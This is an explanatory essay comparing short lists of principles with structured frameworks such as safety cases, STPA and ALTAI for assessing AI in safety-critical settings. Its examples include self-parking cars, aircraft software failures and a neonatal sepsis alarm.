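# Principles or structured frameworks for evaluating AI in safety-critical settings

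## What the two approaches are and how to compare them

A safety-critical setting is one in which a technology's failure can kill or injure people or seriously damage property or the environment, such as flight control, nuclear power, surgery or road traffic. Engineers in these fields practise safety engineering, which, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), aims to make life-critical systems act as intended and do minimal harm even when some components fail. They rely on planned inspections, standardised records, backup defences and the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable.

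AI systems are now used in safety-critical settings, and someone has to judge whether each one is fit for its intended use. The assessor may be an engineer at the manufacturer, a safety officer in a hospital or an official at a regulator.

The two broad approaches to evaluating AI in safety-critical settings are principles-based assessment and structured frameworks. In a principles-based assessment, the assessor judges the system against each principle on a list, without a prescribed model of the system or method of proof. A principle is a short, general statement of what a system should achieve or respect, such as "safe, secure and robust", but not how. A structured framework also lists topics to assess, but it adds a model of the system and specifies how the topics relate, the order of work and the evidence each answer needs. The difference is one of degree, and many real schemes fall between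 the two.

### Why lists became the default

Lists of principles came before structured frameworks. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of ethics guidelines from around the world, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies issued 19 and government agencies 18. The reviewers sorted the contents under eleven principles.

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the terms counted under it |
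|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | equality, non-discrimination, redress |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | safety, security, harm, precaution |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |
| Beneficence | 41 | well-being, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice, self-determination |
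| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

Safety falls under non-maleficence, the duty not to do harm, along with security and precaution. No principle appears in all 84 documents, though the five most common each appear in more than half. Even on these five, the documents sometimes use the same term but disagree about what it requires. For example, documents that call for transparency differ on what a developer should disclose: source code, the use of data, the system's limitations, or investments in AI. A later review, *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022), covered 200 documents.

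Many organisations chose principles partly because they are easy to write early. As *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating advanced AI, points out, policymakers can draft a principle before anyone knows what adequate behaviour would look like, and they need to revise it less often as the technology changes. Principles were also familiar. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) notes that the values in AI guidelines overlap closely with the four classical principles of medical ethics (justice, beneficence, non-maleficence and respect for autonomy), which people without philosophical training already use. Jobin and colleagues mention another suspected motive, that companies publish principles to avoid regulation. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) observes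 that the early guidelines were typically voluntary, with little outside checking.

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI turned such a list into a working tool. After a pilot with over 350 stakeholders, it published *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), a set of self-assessment questions under seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight: people keep the power to decide and to step in
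- technical robustness and safety: the system behaves reliably and stands up to faults and attacks
- privacy and data governance: the organisation protects personal data and controls access to them
- transparency: people can trace the system's decisions and learn its limits
- fairness, which also takes in diversity and access for people with disabilities
- effects on society and the environment, including jobs and democracy
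- accountability: outsiders can audit the system, and people it harms can seek redress

Each requirement has subsections. Technical robustness and safety, for example, has subsections on security, general safety and accuracy, and a last one covering reliability, fall-back plans and reproducibility. An organisation answers questions such as whether it defined risk levels for each specific use, planned for faults (for example, with a duplicate system), and has a procedure for handling low-confidence results. A question under human oversight is about a "stop button" or some other way to abort an operation safely.

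The expert group recommends a mixed team that includes developers, lawyers, managers and the staff who will work with the system, and it wants a fundamental rights assessment beforehand. Organisations may otherwise pick the elements relevant to them or add their own. Many of the questions begin "Did you", and ALTAI sets no standard of proof for answering yes. The group's members also decline to guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the seven requirements.

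The seven requirements are still in use. McCormack and colleagues used them to sort interviews with fifteen industry professionals. They also describe the EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, as turning many of the same concerns into enforceable rules.

### Hazard, harm and the safety case

Structured frameworks come mostly from safety engineering and use its vocabulary. Harm is the injury, loss or adverse experience that people suffer. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, defines both terms more broadly, so that a hazard is any potential source of harm and harm includes damage to property and the environment.

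The narrower sense of hazard comes from the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for a method of hazard analysis. In its example of a nuclear power plant, whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends on the wind and on how close the nearest city is. Engineers cannot control the wind and may have no say over the city, but they can control the release, so the release is the hazard. An assessor who looks for hazards can therefore find a problem before anyone is hurt, even when luck has so far prevented harm.

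*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) adds two earlier links to the chain. An attribute is an observable property of the system, and a criterion is the threshold between its acceptable and unacceptable values. For a hypothetical self-parking car, the distance at which it detects a pedestrian is an attribute, and "at least three metres" is a criterion. If the car fails to meet that criterion, it may keep rolling towards a person who is too close for it to stop, which is a hazard. If it then crushes the person's foot, that injury is the harm.

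ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe. Some risk can therefore remain, but someone has to show that it is tolerable. Engineers often do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the UK Ministry of Defence's online safety guidance, quotes a definition that requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Accidents did much to spread the practice. Porter and colleagues recount that the UK offshore industry formally adopted safety cases after the public inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform.

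Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe three parts. A claim is a statement, true or false, about a property of a particular thing. Evidence is an artefact, such as a set of test results, that establishes facts. The argument is the reasoning that carries a reader from the evidence to the claim. For the parking car, they might run as follows:

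- **Claim:** in a dry, lit car park, at up to 5 km/h, the car stops before it reaches a pedestrian.
- **Argument:** a car that notices every pedestrian at three metres or more, and needs at most one metre to stop, has two metres to spare.
- **Evidence:** detection trials with pedestrians, and measurements of stopping distance on the same surface.

A sceptic can now ask whether the trials included a small child crouching behind a trolley. If they did not, the evidence does not support the word "every", and the developer must either run more trials or make a weaker claim.

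### From a list to a framework

The example of the parking car also shows the stages between the two approaches. With a bare list, such as the five principles the UK government has given its regulators, the assessor has only the word "safe" and personal expertise to work from. A list with questions, such as ALTAI, prompts the assessor to consider specific matters, such as fault tolerance, that the word alone might not bring to mind.

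A process also specifies the order of the work. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) is an intermediate case. It combines a set of pillars, including safety, with activities for each phase of a system's life, from setting its objectives to design and development. The procedure in the ISO/IEC guide goes further, because each step uses the results of the one before. The assessor identifies the likely users, then the intended use and foreseeable misuse, then the hazards at every stage from installation to disposal, and then estimates and evaluates the risk. If the risk is not tolerable, the designers reduce it and the assessor repeats the process. For the parking car, foreseeable misuse might include the driver getting out and walking behind it.

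An argument shows how the findings support the verdict, which an assessor can fail to do even after completing every step of a process. A safety case makes this argument by breaking a top claim into smaller claims and supporting those with evidence. AMLAS, from the University of York, is a method for building such a case in stages for a machine-learning component.

The remaining addition is a model of the whole system. Xia and Zhu (2024), in *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety*, use parking to explain why it matters: testing the model that recognises objects does not establish that the vehicle is safe, because the vehicle must also manoeuvre precisely and avoid obstacles. STPA, the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook (the letters stand for System Theoretic Process Analysis), puts the model near the start. It has four steps:

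1. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They draw the system as a set of control loops, showing who or what controls what, and with what feedback.
3. They take each control action and work out how it could lead to a loss.
4. They write scenarios that explain why such an unsafe action might happen, or why a safe one might not take effect.

For the parking car, the drawing would include the driver. In one possible scenario, the driver stops looking in the mirrors, believing that the sensors cover both sides when they cover only one. No component has failed in this scenario, and testing the detector would not reveal the problem.

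The lists at the two ends can be similar in length. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to keep to about seven to ten system-level hazards, which is hardly longer than ALTAI's list of requirements. But they insist that a hazard must never contain the word "unsafe", since the word adds no information about which condition to prevent, so their analysis could not start from "The system should be safe", even though that is a good principle.

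The stages don't form a strict progression either. A developer can write a safety case around a poor model of the system, and STPA gives much more explicit guidance on finding hazards than on how much evidence is enough to dismiss one. Few schemes supply in equal measure all four additions that define a structured framework.

### Rules, company policies and management standards

A framework differs from a set of rules, which are specific requirements that an inspector can check with little judgement. *From Principles to Rules* gives "do not exceed 70 miles per hour" as an example of a rule and "drive at a reasonable speed" as an example of a principle. Policymakers decide in advance what counts as complying with the rule, whereas drivers have to interpret the principle first and the authorities then judge case by case. Rules can be very detailed, such as those in US biosafety guidance on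 where a laboratory should place its handwashing sinks.

A framework can contain rules or replace them. Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* describes how the UK Ministry of Defence revised its safety standard in 2005. The ministry stopped mandating specific processes and instead required suppliers to justify their systems with safety cases. Suppliers had more freedom to choose how to reach the goal, but a heavier duty to show that they had reached it. An assessment can therefore be structured without its requirements being specific, so the arguments over rules and principles in regulation do not settle the choice between a framework and a list.

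"Framework" has two other common meanings in AI. One is a frontier safety policy, in which a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models sets out how it will handle severe risks from them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an example. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) lists threat models, risk thresholds and model evaluations among the components of such a policy. Such a policy affects what the company develops and releases, but it does not determine whether a hospital should rely on a particular scan reader.

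The other use is a management standard, which concerns how an organisation runs its affairs. Examples are the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, which McCormack and colleagues liken to the existing standard for managing information security. An organisation can have sound procedures for handling risk and still lack a convincing argument for one of its products. The two uses can overlap, though. Xia and Zhu adapt the NIST framework to map which evaluations an AI system needs at each stage of its life.

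### Simplicity, coverage and practical usefulness

Three criteria matter in the comparison, and each needs an observable definition. Simplicity is how little time, expertise and documentation an assessor needs to apply an approach properly. An observer can record the hours, the specialists involved and the pages produced. The hours should include the time spent finding out whether each tick on a checklist is true, because anyone can tick seven boxes in ten minutes without checking.

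Coverage is the share of a system's possible failures and ethical issues that an approach leads the assessor to examine. The cleanest test would give two teams the same system, with problems the experimenters already know, and count how many each team finds using either a list of principles or a framework. An easier method is to look at where existing work clusters. Rismani and colleagues gathered 791 published measures of how well AI systems adhere to Jobin's eleven principles. About 90% fell under fairness, transparency, privacy and trust. The rest were spread across non-maleficence, which includes safety, and six other principles. This count shows where researchers have built measures, but it is weaker evidence of what a careful assessor with a list would notice.

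Practical usefulness means that assessors reach consistent judgements and that those judgements change what people build, approve or withdraw. Two teams can test consistency by assessing the same system separately and comparing their verdicts. A researcher can check the effect by tracing a finding through the records to see whether it led to a redesign, a refusal or no change. An approach with good coverage could still rate poorly on usefulness if it produced a thorough analysis after the decision had been made.

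People who favour short lists hold that a few clear principles direct attention to what matters, and that nearly every organisation has the resources to apply them. People who favour structured frameworks reply that serious failures arise from interactions and unsupported assumptions, which assessors can find reliably only if they model the system and demand evidence. A third camp, including Porter and colleagues, would build the framework from the list by turning each principle into a claim that the developer must argue for and support.

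## The case for a short list of principles

The best evidence that a short list of principles can work in safety-critical settings comes from software engineering, which already has long, detailed standards. DO-178C covers aircraft software, ISO 26262 covers road vehicles, and IEC 61508 applies across industries. Their terms and requirements differ considerably, but Hawkins, Habli and Kelly argue in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* that the same few principles underlie all of them. They call their list "4+1" because the last principle governs how thoroughly developers must establish the other four.

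### Five principles beneath many standards

Each principle is easy to state, and developers have broken the first four with serious results.

1. **Developers define software safety requirements that address the software's contribution to system hazards.** They typically go wrong by writing general requirements that miss a specific failure. Some infusion pumps, which feed drugs into patients, had a fault called key bounce. The software read one key press as several, so a nurse who entered 10 mL per hour could get 100.
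2. **They preserve the intent of those requirements as they break them down into detail.** They violate this when the detailed version no longer means what the original meant, as in an airliner crash at Warsaw in 1993.
3. **They satisfy the requirements.** The usual violation is inadequate testing. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because software shut down the descent engines too early. The tests had not properly covered brief false signals from the touchdown sensors.
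4. **They identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software.** Here a design decision creates a danger that no requirement mentions. On a Boeing 777 in 2005, software had correctly stopped using a failed motion sensor, but a restart wiped out its record of the fault. When the backup sensor failed too, the software went back to the broken one, and the autopilot began to behave dangerously.
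5. **(The "+1") They establish confidence in proportion to the software's contribution to system risk.** Hawkins and colleagues illustrate this one with good practice. The 777's main flight computer had no fallback, so its makers produced extensive evidence, including mathematical proofs. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, a hard-wired system backs up the computerised protection system, so engineers could accept somewhat less evidence about the software. A carmaker would violate the principle by testing the brakes no harder than the radio.

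The Warsaw crash shows how much a single principle can capture. The designers started from a sound requirement that the spoilers and thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft, must not deploy in the air. They had to express "on the ground" in terms that software could check. The spoilers required either more than 12 tons of weight on each main landing gear or wheels turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers required the weight condition. The pilots banked the aircraft against an expected crosswind that did not occur, so it touched down on one side, and the wheel slid on the wet runway instead of spinning. Neither condition was met, so the software blocked both systems, as specified, and the pilots could not override it. Two of the 70 people on board died.

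A machine-learning component can fail in the same way. Suppose the developers of the self-parking car require it to stop for pedestrians, but in effect define "pedestrian" by training images of standing adults. The detector could pass every test on similar images and still miss a crouching child.

Hawkins and colleagues describe the principles as the "immutable core" of any justification that software is safe, constant across industries and projects, with only the degree of confidence varying. However, the three standards they compare cover the principles unevenly. All three cover the third principle well. On the second, they require engineers to trace each detailed requirement back to its parent, but put little emphasis on checking that it preserves the parent's intent. They cover the fourth principle least well, because they treat hazard analysis as a system-level task and do not explicitly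 require it again during software development. All three scale effort to risk, though they measure risk differently.

The list is partly a description of what the standards share and partly a criticism of them, which strengthens the case for it. Engineers could comply with every clause of a long standard and still overlook a hazard that their own design decisions created, and a list of five sentences is enough to expose the gap. Hawkins and colleagues warn that people who work through standards clause by clause easily lose sight of the purpose, but they don't suggest dropping the standards. A later proposal for aircraft equipment, the Overarching Properties, goes further by offering three properties as a sufficient basis for approval.

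The 4+1 principles are also unusual for a list because the items are ordered and related. They follow the path from a hazard to a requirement, then to a detailed design and a finished product. The first principle depends on a hazard analysis of the whole system, and the methods for that analysis take entire handbooks to describe.

### Principles when nobody knows the right rules

Another argument for principles is that regulators may not know enough to write good rules. *From Principles to Rules*, by Schuett and colleagues, is about regulating frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Rules are cheap to enforce and let companies know exactly what is required, but whoever writes them must already know the right behaviour. Rules also tend to cover harmless cases and miss harmful ones, and companies can game them, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions tests.

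Principles leave it to developers to work out the right behaviour, since they are more likely to have the expertise and have a reason to invent better safety measures. But developers get less legal certainty, regulators spend more on case-by-case judgements, and it can be unclear who is accountable when a measure proves inadequate.

Schuett and colleagues make three recommendations for the early years of regulation:

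- Policymakers should require developers to follow high-level principles, and write rules only where they already know enough, for instance about which categories of information to report.
- Regulators and independent third parties should closely oversee how developers comply. They might demand a safety case before each deployment, or station officials permanently in developers' offices.
- Governments should urgently build up regulators' capacity, so that officials can tell a good safety case from a poor one.

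They expect the approach to become more rule-based as best practices emerge. They also list the assumptions behind their advice and accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if some of those assumptions are wrong.

| Assumption | How it bears on the choice |
|---|---|
| A. People understand the risks of frontier AI poorly, and the risks change fast | Requirements must adapt, and regulators need discretion |
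| B. Many safety practices are still immature | Nobody knows which behaviour to prescribe |
| C. Frontier developers are best placed to invent safety practices | Principles leave them room, and a reason to invest |
| D. Developers' incentives do not match the public interest | Developers need close oversight, under either approach |
| E. Regulators have limited expertise and information | Developers should carry the burden of finding good practices |
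| F. Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules | Principles are more feasible |
| G. Frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty | The vagueness of principles is affordable |

Events since 2024 support A and B fairly well. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a danger threshold in the company's own policy for help with making weapons of mass destruction. If a developer cannot tell whether its model has crossed a threshold it set itself, a legislator would struggle to set a better one. The episode also gives C some support, since Anthropic had devised both the threshold and the safeguards. California's law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, is similar to what Schuett and colleagues recommend. Large developers largely decide the content of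 the safety framework they must publish and follow, but they must report critical incidents by a fixed deadline.

D also looks sound. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety policy to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which is the kind of competitive pressure the assumption describes. E is weaker than it was, at least in Britain, where the government's AI Security Institute has built a technical staff that tests leading models before release. But the institute is not a regulator, and companies give it access voluntarily. G, which rested on there being only a handful of rich frontier developers, has also weakened, because in January 2025 the much smaller Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones. F remains largely untested, because the European Commission could not enforce the AI Act's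 duties on general-purpose models until August 2026.

Even if all seven assumptions held, the argument would apply only to frontier developers. Schuett and colleagues want a lighter regime for the great majority of AI systems, whose risks are smaller and better understood. The argument does not transfer easily to aviation, where regulators have decades of expertise and many safety practices are mature. It is also an argument for principles over rules, rather than over structured frameworks. They suggest safety cases as one way to check compliance, so a regulator could follow their advice in full by putting a short list of principles in the law and requiring a structured framework as proof.

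### A shared language for cases nobody foresaw

Doctors often face cases that no rule covers, and medical ethics has a well-known short list of principles for them. The philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set it out in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979. Beauchamp (1994), in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, summarises the four: respect people's capacity to make their own decisions (autonomy), avoid causing harm (nonmaleficence), provide benefits and balance them against risks and costs (beneficence), and distribute benefits, risks and costs fairly (justice). Each is a firm obligation unless a conflicting obligation outweighs it. The principles leave a lot of room for judgement, but Beauchamp does not regard this as a defect, because rules are not always available.

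Suppose a hospital buys an AI system to look for fractures, and staff discover that it can also predict dementia from the same scans. No procedure covers this, but an ethics committee can begin at once by asking whether patients would want to know, what a wrong prediction would do to them, whether any treatment could help, and whether the prediction works equally well for everyone. A doctor, a software engineer and a patient representative can follow that discussion without agreeing on a moral theory.

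The list's origins suggest that this was much of its value from the start. In 1974 the US Congress set up a commission on the ethics of research with human subjects, when researchers faced many codes and laws that sometimes conflicted. The commission's report set out three broad principles, which became a basis for the four. Annoni (2026) recounts in *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics* that even the list's harshest critics grant that these broad principles made a consensus possible among members who would never have agreed on a more detailed account of morality. Harris, in *In praise of unprincipled ethics*, also concedes that the four principles are a useful checklist for newcomers, and perhaps for committees without much ethical expertise, but thinks the field would become sterile if everyone in it worked this way.

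Users can also extend the list. Luciano Floridi and colleagues proposed a fifth principle for AI, explicability, which concerns whether people can explain a system's outputs and what led to them. Critics replied that it only serves the other four. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* answers that principles were always meant to fall between general moral norms and the practical demands of medicine, so one that helps people apply the others can still belong on the list.

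### What medicine has and AI development lacks

By 2024, many AI ethicists agreed that focusing on high-level principles had been insufficient at best, according to *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024). But *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), which is about ethics for software engineers, describes current approaches as still drawing mainly on principles.

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) gives the best-known explanation of why a list of principles that works in medicine may not work in AI. Mittelstadt argues that medicine's principles succeed because of four supporting conditions, all of which AI development lacks.

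Doctors broadly share the goal of promoting the patient's health, and they have a fiduciary duty to act in the patient's best interests, while private AI developers mostly answer to shareholders. Medicine also has a long professional history with settled norms. The American Medical Association published its first code in 1847 and has since developed it into a highly detailed guide, while the codes of the two largest computing associations remain short and theoretical. Medicine has proven methods for turning principles into practice, such as ethics review committees and accreditation. It also holds its members accountable. A negligent doctor can face a malpractice claim or lose the licence to practise, but most countries do not require software engineers to have a licence.

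Mittelstadt argues that without these supports, agreement on a word like "fairness" hides disagreements that appear only when someone has to build something. A company can sign up to a list without giving anything up and gain a reputation for trustworthiness. Mittelstadt also cites a meta-analysis which found that professional codes had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them.

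This is a strong objection to principles for AI in general, but it is weakest in safety-critical settings. Institutions in these fields already have much of what Mittelstadt says is missing. A radiologist who uses an AI scan reader still has duties to the patient, and an aircraft manufacturer still needs a regulator's approval. Since 2019, the EU's AI Act has also added some of the missing accountability. But a gap remains further up the supply chain, where the people who trained the model may have no duty to the patient and may never learn what their decisions led to.

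A defender of lists can also argue, against Mittelstadt, that principles can help create professional norms as well as depend on them. A principle can change what professionals regard as normal before anyone has written detailed rules. Doctors once thought it proper to withhold a distressing diagnosis, and Beauchamp quotes an influential English physician who in 1803 called it a "gross and unfeeling wrong" to tell some patients the truth. Respect for autonomy has since become central to medical ethics, and doctors now expect to seek a patient's informed consent. But medicine had schools, journals and licensing boards to spread the new norm, so this reply only partly answers the objection.

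### The charge that a list is only a checklist

Two other philosophers, Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert, had already criticized the use of the four principles in medicine. In 1990 they coined the word "principlism" for the practice of using principles in place of moral theory. Annoni reconstructs the dispute, including a later version of the critique that Clouser and Gert wrote with Charles Culver.

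The critics' main point is that a useful principle is shorthand for a theory. John Stuart Mill's principle of utility is short, but anyone unsure what it requires can work it out from Mill's utilitarianism. Beauchamp and Childress took what they found valuable in several incompatible theories without keeping the theories themselves. The critics say the resulting principles are chapter headings that remind people of things to consider, and that they "provide a guide only when no guide is needed".

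Clouser and Gert add that the principles do not clearly separate what morality requires from what it only encourages. Autonomy covers both "do not deceive patients", which is a requirement, and "help patients to make better decisions", which has no natural limit. The same problem arises in assessing AI. "Robust" might mean a minimum that a system must meet before use, or a quality of which more is always better, so assessors cannot tell from the word alone whether a shortfall should block approval.

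In the latest edition of their book, as Annoni quotes it, Beauchamp and Childress concede that it is unreasonable to expect more than a classification scheme from the principles until someone interprets and specifies them. Their defence is that people should go on to do so. *Specification* means adding content to a principle until it can guide action. Beauchamp gives the example of a doctor who also does research, and so has duties to both present and future patients. A first specification might forbid doctors to use their own patients as research subjects. If that blocks research that would benefit everyone, a second might allow the dual role only when the doctor fully discloses it and any conflict of interest. People test each version against the other norms and the judgements they are most confident about, and revise whichever fits worst, a method known as reflective equilibrium.

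*Balancing* is for conflicts that remain. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024) applies Beauchamp and Childress's six conditions for a justified trade-off to AI. The decision-maker must have good reasons for preferring one principle, a realistic prospect of achieving the aim, and no morally better alternative. They must also infringe the other principle as little as possible, minimise the bad effects, and treat everyone affected impartially.

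On requirements and ideals, Beauchamp and Childress reply that morality does require some help for others, and that their book is about a profession. Doctors have positive duties to their patients that strangers do not have. Clouser and Gert partly admit this, and Annoni judges that the admission fatally weakens this part of their critique. Engineers can make the same reply, because a supplier's contract or a regulator can turn an ideal into a duty.

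The objection that survives concerns impartiality. Two people can specify the same principle in opposite ways, each following the method correctly, and the method gives no way to decide between them. The sixth condition demands impartial treatment, but Annoni argues that Beauchamp and Childress never define impartiality, and could not do so without adopting some of the theory they wanted to avoid. A doctor who decides that "respect for autonomy" permits withholding information is judging her own case. So is a company that decides what "safe" means for its own product. (How often assessors actually diverge is an empirical question, and one study of nursing-home inspectors suggests that broad standards need not produce inconsistent verdicts.)

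### Which lists survive the objections

Clouser and Gert's criticism applies to some lists more than others. The 4+1 principles rest on a theory of how software comes to cause accidents, though this is an engineering theory rather than a moral one. An engineer who is unsure what "preserve the intent" requires can ask how the detailed design might still lead to the hazard. Neither "safe, secure and robust" nor ALTAI's seven requirements have such a theory behind them, though ALTAI's questions supply some of the missing detail. For ethical matters such as fairness, there may be no agreed theory, and the medical list's ability to start discussion is useful even if it cannot settle the argument.

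Having someone other than the developer judge the specification is a practical remedy for the impartiality problem that does not require a moral theory. Schuett and colleagues build this into their proposal, and their case for principles depends heavily on it.

A short list is therefore a good place to start when nobody yet knows the right rules, and a good way to check whether a long standard has lost its purpose. It is much harder to defend as the whole assessment, because each of the three arguments for it relies on something outside the list: a hazard analysis in software engineering, a capable regulator in frontier AI, and an established profession in medicine. A start-up that checks its own scan reader against five principles and then approves it may have none of these.

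## The case for a structured framework

Supporters of structured frameworks want the assessment to include work, such as hazard analysis, that a short list of principles leaves to others. They think safety depends on how the parts of a system interact, so an assessor who checks one quality at a time can approve every part and still miss a danger.

### Accidents in which the parts worked

A system failure occurs when parts that are all working correctly interact in a way nobody expected, unlike a component failure, in which a part breaks. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) attributes many of the worst recent accidents to system failures, or to component faults that escalated into them. Its examples include Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447. The Warsaw crash also fits the definition of a system failure, since the software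 worked as specified.

Bloomfield and Rushby think such failures often happen because analysts draw the boundary of the system too narrowly, including the machine and its operators but leaving out the organisation around them. Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026) make a related point about aviation in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*. They argue that an AI system's safety depends on the other systems, the people and their procedures, and the conditions at the time, so it is not an intrinsic property of the system. If so, nobody can say whether an AI scan reader is safe without knowing which hospital will use it and what the doctors there will do with its results.

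Suppose an assessor works through a list and is satisfied that the scan reader is accurate, that it explains its results, and that a doctor makes the final decision. A doctor who sees accurate results with persuasive explanations every day may still stop checking them, and then no longer provides real oversight. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) criticizes AI ethics in general for a similar problem, in which people treat bias, transparency, privacy and safety as independent issues although they affect one another.

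A thoughtful assessor could notice this with only a list, because "safe" covers interactions as well as parts, but could also finish the list without considering interactions. Interactions are also only part of the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves concentrate on component failures, because current AI components are unreliable enough to cause many failures on their own.

### Meeting the intention and avoiding harm

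Another argument for frameworks concerns what the assessor checks the system against. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that AI developers have merged value alignment with safety, which safety engineers keep apart. Value alignment means designing a system so that its goals and behaviour match human values. To an engineer this is a system requirement, a statement of what people want the system to do. Safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, including harm it does while meeting all its requirements.

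Khlaaf gives the example of a self-driving car that must move into the correct lane before a turn. The car could meet that requirement every time by cutting across traffic. The matching safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. To arrive at this requirement, engineers would have to ask who else is on the road and how the manoeuvre could hurt them, rather than only how to reach the correct lane.

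An alignment researcher could answer that people value not being hit by cars, so a properly aligned car would not cut across traffic. Khlaaf replies that even a well-meant specification leaves some harms unexplored, so a separate risk assessment is still necessary. This seems right, and it also counts against lists of principles, since most principles describe what a good system achieves. But Khlaaf also denies that alignment is part of safety at all, which is harder to accept. An AI system that pursues a goal its developers did not intend creates hazards, so evidence about its goals belongs in its safety case.

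Khlaaf is just as critical of people who borrow the wrong engineering methods, such as failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers work out how each part could fail and what would follow. This method suits hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Software fails because of flaws in its design, so the remedy is to change the design. A part-by-part analysis can also miss problems that emerge only in the whole system.

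Khlaaf therefore recommends methods that examine the whole system under a defined set of operating conditions, called an operational design domain. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, rather than vehicles in general. Khlaaf would likewise have assessors examine a general-purpose AI model separately for each intended use. Estimating risk requires estimating how likely failures are, which Khlaaf concedes is still an open problem for AI, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

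### STPA and an alarm for infant sepsis

STPA, the four-step hazard analysis method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, is designed to find dangerous interactions. Early users applied it mostly to aircraft, power plants and similar systems. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts it for AI as PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). The paper applies PHASE to an image generator that artists use for storyboards, an insulin pump whose software learns each patient's dose, and an alarm for sepsis in premature babies.

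Late-onset sepsis is a dangerous infection that appears after the first week of life, and its symptoms resemble those of other conditions. A Dutch hospital was developing a linear regression, a simple statistical model, to warn doctors before they would otherwise suspect it. When Rismani and colleagues analysed the system, it was making predictions for research, but doctors were not yet acting on them.

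In the first step, the analysts listed the losses they wanted to prevent, mainly the death or injury of a baby, but also others such as wasted time, damage to a doctor's reputation and loss of the patient's privacy. They then drew three boundaries, around data collection, model development and clinical use, and looked for hazards within each. One hazard in the data was that the records might reflect a doctor's existing suspicion. If doctors order a certain test only when they suspect sepsis, for instance, the model may learn to detect that suspicion, making it useless as an early warning. In clinical use, a doctor might misunderstand the alarm, treat a baby who does not have sepsis, or diagnose the infection too late.

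In the second step they drew the control structure and found they needed two versions. If doctors are free to ignore the alarm, they are at the top of the diagram and the alarm is feedback to them. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the alarm system moves above the doctors because it now constrains what they do. The software is identical in both versions, so an assessor who looked only at the model would have no reason to ask which policy the hospital had chosen.

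For the third step, STPA has standard prompts: someone may fail to take a control action, take it when they should not, take it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or continue it for too long. The analysts found twelve unsafe actions in clinical use.

| Control action | Missing | Wrong | Badly timed or excessive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system alerts the doctor | No alarm when the risk is high | False alarm | Late alarm, or too many alarms |
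| The doctor orders a blood test | No test when the baby needs one | Unnecessary test | Test too late or too early |
| The doctor diagnoses and prescribes | No treatment for a baby with sepsis | Treatment based on a misread alarm | Treatment too late or too early |

The fourth step explains how these actions could come about. In one scenario, the alarm sounds so often for minor reasons that doctors begin to ignore it or switch it off, and miss a real case. In another, a doctor takes the absence of an alarm as a sign that the baby is well. The table suggests further possibilities. Blood cultures tend to reveal the infection only when it is well advanced, so a correct early alarm could prompt a test that is done properly but comes back negative. The doctor could then decide to wait, leaving the baby untreated.

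Rismani and colleagues argue that an audit of the model alone could find its accuracy and fairness acceptable and still miss hazards like these. The analysis also helps locate responsibility. If a baby is harmed, investigators can ask whether the problem began with the data, the model, the doctor's understanding of the model, or some combination. *From Silos to Systems* also adds a class of scenarios for AI in which retraining, updates or wider use change what the system can do faster than the safeguards change.

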